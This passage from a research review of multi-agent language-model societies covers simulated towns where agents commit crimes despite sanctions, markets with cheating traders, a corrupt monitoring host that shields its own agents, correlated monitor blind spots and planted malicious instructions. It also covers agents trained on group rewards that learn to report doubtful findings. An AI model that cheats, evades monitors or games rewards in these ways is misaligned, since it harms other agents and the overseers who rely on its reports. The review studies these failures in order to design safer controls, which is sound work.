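| Refusal | Police station | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Punishment, police odds | Anywhere | 2 | 154 | 50 | 21 |
| Punishment, signed record | Anywhere | 2 | 118 | 39 | 36 |

The zero under refusal follows from the design, so it is less informative than the fact that these five towns kept working. On the last day, each town still had at least half its agents alive and was still passing votes. In the first study, one of the three towns with refusal collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

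Once agents could report crimes from anywhere, a signed record that proved every reported crime seems to have helped, since crime was lower with it in four of five pairs of runs. But the agents' instructions also said that reported crimes were "always proven", and this statement may have mattered more than the record itself. We can't tell whether punishment reduced crime at all, because the study had no town without punishment and its best version averaged 11.8 crimes per simulated day, close to the 12.7 without any control in the previous study.

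Most of the crimes came from one agent, Anchor, whose profile told it to "manufacture productive conflict". When agents could report from anywhere, Anchor committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Half the time, a sanctioned agent committed another crime within about an hour. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that sanctions did not deter the agent that received them. They attribute the lower crime when proof was certain to the other agents, but their figures don't fully support this. Anchor's crimes fell from 126 to 107 and the others' from 28 to 11, so Anchor accounts for slightly more than half of the drop.

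The penalties were also too weak to deter a rational offender. An offender gained 80 points of influence by intimidating someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. Because only a third of crimes were reported, the average penalty was about 69 points per crime, even if every report was proven. Victims would have had to report at least 38% of crimes for the average penalty to match the gain. The experiment therefore doesn't show that language-model agents ignore sanctions that outweigh the gain.

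Both kinds of control had side effects. In the third study alone, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Agents that were refused kept trying, and in one town with limited allowances, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how much refusal might obstruct honest agents. They also designed the rule system they tested, though they published their code and reported every run.

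### Eight ways to run a market

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) found a similar advantage for prevention among 18 traders running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each trader produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A trader could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and give nothing in return. After round 50, Ng and Shen gradually added programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of 34 traders. They ran the market for 200 rounds, once with messages alone and once with each of seven institutions.

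| Institution | Average honest trader's total gain |
|---|---|
| Mediator | 1,556 |
| Freedom to cut and form trading links | 1,352 |
| Outside regulator | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court for complaints | 852 |
| Punishment by other traders | 685 |

If both sides hand a trade to the mediator, it completes the exchange and neither can cheat. The service is free, and traders used it for 58% of trades. Contracts were also meant to offer protection, but traders often rejected them or let them expire, and breached 21% of those that came due.

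Under the institution that performed worst, a trader could spend one unit of its own gains to destroy three of another trader's. The punishments themselves may have caused much of the loss, since this market was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. Ng and Shen instead blame free-riding, meaning that traders left others to pay for punishment. But if traders had declined to punish, this market should have done about as well as the one with messages only. With one run per institution, the smaller differences in the table could be chance.

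### Monitors with their own weaknesses

A mediator or a system that refuses crimes works only if whoever runs it is honest. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this in their final study by dividing the ten agents among three organisations. In one version, a single organisation hosted the town, refused crimes and judged reports. In the other, an action needed approval from every organisation except the one whose agent proposed it. Each figure below covers five runs.

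| Who checked | Crimes if all were honest | Crimes if one organisation cheated | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 0 | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| All three organisations | 0 | 0 | 0 of 55 |

The cheating host let its own agents commit crimes and upheld none of the 42 complaints against them. These outcomes follow from the rules, so the study's main empirical finding is how the agents reacted. Agents from the two honest organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. A society evidently can't count on such agents to notice that its court is corrupt and replace it. Under shared checking, one organisation might be able to hold up everyone else's legitimate actions by withholding approval, but the study didn't test this.

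Honest monitors can all make the same mistakes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that agents built on the same model make correlated choices, so many agents tend to repeat the same poor decision. Adding monitors, like adding voters, therefore helps little if the same violations fool all of them.

A monitor that reads the group's discussion may adopt the group's view. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents change their choices when they are unsure and their peers seem confident. Monitors could avoid some of this pressure by recording their verdicts before they see anyone else's. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that prediction markets could delay showing traders the majority view.

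Slow enforcement can create swings like those in the computational ecosystem. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which breaking a rule gains *a* and being punished costs *C*. The authority punishes more often when it sees more rule-breakers, but its information is out of date. The population has a balance point at which a share *x* of agents break the rule. The balance becomes unstable when the delay exceeds

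*π* / [2*k* · *a* · *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *a*/*C*)]

The constant *k* measures how sharply the authority switches from tolerance to punishment. If *a* = 1, *C* = 2, *x* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, the longest safe delay is about 1.5 time units. Doubling *k* halves that delay, so a slow monitor should respond gradually.

Itkin also simulated 240 simple agents on a network. When agents reacted at once to the authority's apparent alertness, large swings never occurred without a delay but occurred in 96% of runs when the delay reached eight steps. Agents with a fixed policy never produced large swings, while agents that learned from past punishments produced them in 66% of runs at a delay of 20 steps. Itkin did not test language models, which may react differently.

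Monitors can also interfere with one another. Two enforcers that notice the same violation might each deduct 50 credits, so the offender pays twice. If they all rely on the same outdated figures, they might all intervene at once and then all stop, which would make the swings worse.

### Diverse monitors, outside authority and limits on contact

Combining different monitors could reduce shared blind spots, but the evidence for language models is less encouraging than for simpler agents. Diversity stabilised the computational ecosystem, where the agents were simple programs choosing between resources. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed two language models in a vote, their errors became less similar but accuracy hardly improved. The three organisations in the simulated town had different owners but applied the same rules, so their checks protected against a dishonest owner but would not have caught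 a harm that the rules left out.

Ng and Shen tested outside authority with a regulator, a fixed program that tracked four signals, including how often each trader cheated, and escalated from warnings to fines and then suspension. Honest traders gained 7% more than with messages alone, and the gains were spread more evenly than with the mediator. Such a program can't follow the majority of traders but, like an observer/controller, it can miss harms that nobody thought to measure. Lee and colleagues propose, but have not tested, auditing whole groups as well as single agents, which might reveal patterns that no individual record shows.

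There is more evidence for limits on contact. Traders that could see reputation scores, cut links with cheats and seek new partners gained 12% more than those that could only exchange messages. Reputation scores alone did not help. Ng and Shen cite an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which a similar combination raised cooperation from 0.19 to 0.85. Filtering messages is a milder option. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a test by Paul and Nandy on a six-agent system, in which signed messages and checks between agents cut the success rate of planted malicious instructions from 31.2% to 4.2%.

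Limits on contact can also prevent useful cooperation. When He and colleagues divided facts among several agents, the agents could reliably find the right answer only by sharing those facts. Lee and colleagues point out that a platform may sometimes need to widen its communication channels, for instance when agents form cliques that keep information to themselves.

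## How can a society recognise useful emergent behaviour and keep it?

The rules and monitors inside a society mostly prevent harm. When agents happen on a good way of working together, the society also needs a way to keep it, or the next team will have to discover it again. After the July attack this happened by accident, when new agents found the old message board and copied its practice of signing messages. Doing it deliberately takes four steps:

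1. Notice that the agents have started to behave in a new way.
2. Work out whether the new behaviour caused the success or merely accompanied it.
3. Store the behaviour in a form that agents can use again, such as an instruction, a program or a change to a model's weights.
4. Test the stored version on new cases.

Detectors of emergence can help with the first step. Working out the cause is harder, because much of what happens during a successful run contributes nothing to its success.

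### Remembering which agents helped

Minsky's *K-Lines* (1979) made an early proposal for the third step. In this proposal, a mind that has a good idea records its active agents in a K-line, and switching them on again later restores part of the earlier mental state. *The Society of Mind* illustrates this with an analogy from Kenneth Haase. You smear your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle, so every tool you use gets a red mark. Next time, you take out all the red tools before you start.

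A record of this kind can help even when a new problem only resembles the old one and repeating the old solution would fail. Singh adds that the record can bring back memories of false starts, which the final solution leaves out. The next section of the book, *Re-membering*, explains that the old agents are active alongside those already working on the new problem, and with luck the two sets work together.

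The paint also marks a wrench you tried that didn't fit. Minsky admits that K-lines would need "more clever policies" to avoid this. Similarly, an engineer who saved all the roles and instructions from a successful team of chatbots would keep the agent that wasted the team's time along with the one that found the answer.

### Adding rules and testing their effect

*Disciplined Exploitation of Emergent Properties* (Rousis, 2016) describes a nine-step framework that makes it easier to identify the cause of emergent behaviour. Designers first separate the functions that ordinary engineering can provide from the properties that should emerge, such as the ability to adapt. They build a model of the ordinary system and check it for errors. Then they add local rules that might produce the desired property, simulate the extended system, and compare the result with their prediction. If the prediction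 fails, they revise the rules and try again.

Checking the ordinary model first matters because a bug can look like an emergent property or hide one. If the designer has already removed the bugs, a change in behaviour probably comes from the added rules.

The framework grew out of a simulated peer-to-peer network designed by Ognen Paunovski. Each node offers services and sends its neighbours any requests that it can't meet. It gains energy when it helps to fulfil a request and loses energy when it communicates. Nodes with enough energy can reproduce, and those with none die. Nodes that offer popular services can therefore multiply, which might let the network grow to meet rising demand without a central manager. Selection preserves useful behaviour because successful nodes pass on their characteristics.

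Rousis wrote a formal description of the network, and a separate program based on it reproduced many of the original findings. These findings are therefore less likely to have come from a quirk in Paunovski's software. But a designer can't use the framework to work out which local rules to try, and Rousis doubts that strict guidelines for this step are possible.

### Searching for rules automatically

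A computer can also search for the rules. In *Towards Evolutionary Emergence*, Bremer and Lehnhoff used Cartesian genetic programming, which represents a program as a network of simple operations. The method changes programs at random and keeps the versions that work best. Each program controlled a swarm of particles searching for the lowest point of a mathematical function. A particle could use its own position, the function's value there, and the best particle's position.

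At first, scoring every program on a single function led evolution to produce a program with the answer written into it. With several functions, the swarm learned to travel along a path that passed through all the answers. Shifting each function by a random distance in every training episode solved this by making memorised positions useless.

The resulting swarm searched, but not very well. With 10,000 evaluations of a simple bowl-shaped function, it missed the lowest value by 0.006 on average, compared with 0.016 for random search and 0.00005 for a standard swarm method designed by people. On a bumpier function it did worse than random search, with an average error of 0.18 against 0.007. Bremer and Lehnhoff found that with 200,000 evaluations it was significantly better than random search.

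Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, searched without a specific goal. They simulated 24 robots with one or two sensors, each of which detects only whether another robot is in its line of sight. A robot's entire program is a short list of wheel speeds and, with two sensors, the angle of the second one. The search combines human judgement with evolution:

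1. A neural network reduces a picture of the robots' tracks to five numbers, so that similar patterns get similar numbers.
2. A person sorts some of the pictures into groups, which teaches the network which differences matter to people.
3. The search repeatedly alters the robots' programs and favours those whose patterns differ most from all the earlier ones.
4. The computer groups the results and picks one example of each group for a person to inspect.

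With two sensors, this method found 6.1 distinct behaviours on average, compared with 5.1 for an earlier method that used measurements chosen by experts and 4.4 for random sampling. A filter that discards unpromising programs in advance may explain some of the advantage, since adding it to the earlier method raised that method's average to 5.3.

The experiments also revealed two behaviours that nobody had known such simple robots could produce. In the first, an outer ring of robots circles an inner ring. In the second, the robots follow a closed path that curves inwards in places. Random sampling found the second behaviour once in 160 tries, but the new method never found it. No search that used the filter found it either, so the filter may have removed it, but the behaviour is so rare that this could be chance. The method rewards novelty and leaves people to judge whether the behaviours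 it finds are useful.

### Agents that choose their own hub

Language-model agents can invent a useful arrangement while they work. He and colleagues gave four copies of Qwen3.8-27B the HiddenBench problems, in which each agent holds different facts. Each agent could read only one message but could give its reading allowance to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough allowance to read every private fact and became a hub. Accuracy across all runs was 67.7%, compared with 49.6% when the researchers forbade transfers. The agents and problems were the same in both conditions, so the 18-point gain is good evidence that the transfers helped.

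When the agents could also agree on roles before reading, accuracy rose to 82.2%, close to the 86.3% of a group whose hub the researchers chose. In another version, a cap on the allowance prevented any agent from reading everyone's facts directly. The agents then formed relays, in which one agent passes on another's facts together with its own, and accuracy rose from 57.1% to 68.9%.

The ability to organise in this way was rare. None of the other five models tested formed hubs in more than 4.5% of runs or gained more than 3.6 points from transfers. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because one of the five was several times larger.

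The self-organised group also used as many tokens as 21 lone agents, almost twice as many as the group with an assigned hub. It used about two thirds of them on coordination, mostly negotiating transfers and waiting for the hub. The group therefore remained below pass@*n*, the top level of the equal-budget ladder.

He and colleagues then had the model write instructions for its own group. On the 56 problems used for this test, the results were as follows:

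| Organisation | Accuracy | Cost in lone agents | Pass@n at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents organise themselves | 69.0% | 23.4 | 79.0% |
| Written instructions | 87.9% | 9.2 | 67.4% |

With the instructions, the group scored above pass@n while using less than half the tokens. Using fewer tokens helped because it also lowered the pass@n score the group had to beat. Against the original 79.0%, the group's lead would have been 9 points, within the margin of error. He and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the lone agents came from a different batch of runs.

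However, the model wrote these instructions from the rules of the task alone, without learning from the group's experience, and they already described a hub. Another version, which the model revised four times after reading records of how groups had behaved, scored 86.2%, so experience added nothing here. Experience did help under the cap, where the best arrangement is less obvious. There the revised instructions scored 84.0%, against 73.2% for those based only on the rules.

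### Training on the group's own work

Training can store a habit in the model's weights, so agents don't need written instructions. He et al. tried this with groups of four copies of Qwen3.5-9B. In each round, the group worked on new tasks, an automatic check selected acceptable outputs, and the model was trained on those outputs. A new version replaced the current one only if it did better in a direct comparison.

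| Benchmark | What the check selected | Score before | Score after | Successful rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench (rearranging blocks) | Plans that worked in a simulator | 61.3% | 95.0% | 4 of 4 |
| HiddenBench (combining divided facts) | Answers that matched those of agents with all the facts | 50.9% | 88.6% | 5 of 8 |
| Hanabi (a cooperative card game) | The highest-scoring games | 0 out of 25 | 4.5 out of 25 | 6 of 10 |

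The percentages are probably slightly too high because the researchers measured them on the same problems they had used to choose among candidates. Gains also shrank over time, from 29.5 points in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth on new PlanBench problems. This was partly because few problems remained that the group could solve only some of the time.

Testing many candidates on the same problems may lead to choosing a lucky one. He and his colleagues therefore compared each chosen candidate with the current version on problems that no earlier round had used. A candidate no better than the current version would still pass this comparison about 5% of the time on PlanBench and about 16% of the time on Hanabi. One or two of the small late gains on Hanabi could therefore be due to chance, but the early gains are far too large for that.

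Several other tests checked whether extra training alone explained the gains:

- **Solo training:** In a second HiddenBench run, the group reached 83.6%. Agents that trained on their own solo answers, with the same limits on tasks and training text, also improved but stayed far behind.
- **Old games:** A Hanabi group that kept training on games from one fixed generation stalled at about 2.9 points. The group that trained on each new generation's games reached 4.5.
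- **Old messages:** On SplitBench, a larger set of problems with divided facts, the researchers trained the first generation further in two ways. One version learned from its own messages and the other from the untrained model's. Relative to pass@n, the first version did 19.2 points better. In repeats with four more random seeds, its lead averaged 11.5 points and was positive in all eight comparisons.

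He and colleagues also tested whether the agents had simply become better at solving problems. An agent given all the facts was right 92.7% of the time before training and 92.6% after the first round. But on problems that agents could solve alone with all the facts, the group's accuracy when the facts were divided among its members rose by 17.7 points, because the agents had learned to share what they knew.

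PlanBench had no solo-training control, and individual agents clearly improved on it. The share of first drafts that contained a valid plan rose from 37.1% to 67.2%. The share of responses cut off at the length limit fell from 59.8% to 26.5%, so some of the gain may have come from finishing within the limit.

These experiments show that a group can produce useful training material for its successors, but people still did much of the work of recognising useful behaviour. On SplitBench, the check mainly accepted opening messages that stated all of an agent's private facts and took no position, so the researchers had already decided which habit to keep. On HiddenBench, the check relied on agents that had seen every fact, which would be impossible in a society that keeps facts separate for privacy.

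### Rewards that spread the wrong habit

When individual messages can't be checked, training needs a way to divide credit for the group's result. He et al. tested several ways in a task where four small agents looked for contradictions planted in software documentation. Before training, 33.3% of the contradictions the group reported were correct. This fell to 12.2% when each agent was rewarded for its own success, and to 15.3% when every agent received the team's score. In both cases, agents learned to report more doubtful findings.

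Shapley credit, a rule from game theory, worked better. It imagines the agents joining the team one at a time, measures how much each changes the score, and averages over every possible order. A simplified version of an example from He and colleagues gives a team 4 points for each different true finding and takes away 1 for each false one:

| Agent's findings | Own success | Team reward | Shapley credit |
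|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: two true | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent B: one true, also found by A, and one false | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent C: three false | −3 | 4 | −3 |

Under the team reward, agent C reports three false findings and still receives the same reward as agent A. Shapley credit splits the credit for the shared finding between A and B, and penalises the agent that reported each false finding. After training with this rule, 58.4% of the group's reports were correct, but the group still found only 9.2% of the planted contradictions, up from 6.2%.

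Dividing credit fairly doesn't help if the score rewards the wrong thing. The training filter for early Hanabi candidates had removed every uncertain play, so they played fewer cards, which was the main reason they lost fewer lives. Recording the number of cards played alongside the lives lost revealed the problem.

A useless custom can also survive because it happened to coincide with success. If a society tests 20 useless customs with a 5% error rate and keeps any that pass, it has a 64% chance of keeping at least one. Once everybody follows the custom, it is present in every success, so the records seem to support it. The best protection is to drop the custom in some randomly chosen runs and see whether the results get worse, much as He and colleagues did when they forbade transfers.

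### Habits that stop working

A behaviour may also help in the conditions where it developed and fail elsewhere. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, tested this by moving behaviours from a simulator to eight real robots. An ordinary simulator yielded 18 sets of rules that produced a recognisable pattern, but only five worked on the real robots within three attempts. After the researchers adjusted the simulator to match the robots' measured friction and sensing, 27 of 30 worked. The comparison is slightly uneven because half of those 30 came from a different search method.

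One behaviour failed when real robots used the same rules as the simulated ones. The simulated robots followed the edge of their enclosure by sliding along its frictionless walls, but friction with real walls stopped the real ones.

Language-model agents can have the same problem. In later HiddenBench generations, agents trained for group work often gave answers in an unreadable format when they worked alone. The July attack may be a more serious case, if OpenAI's training in collaboration led agents to cooperate where they should have worked alone.

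He and colleagues guarded against such side effects by rejecting any HiddenBench candidate whose accuracy on a separate set of control problems fell too low. This check protects only against changes that the control problems cover. A society should therefore store each habit with a record of the conditions in which it worked, and test it again when the model, the tools or the tasks change. A habit that fails is easier to remove if it was stored as written instructions than if it was trained into the model, because going back to older weights also discards everything else the model has learned since.
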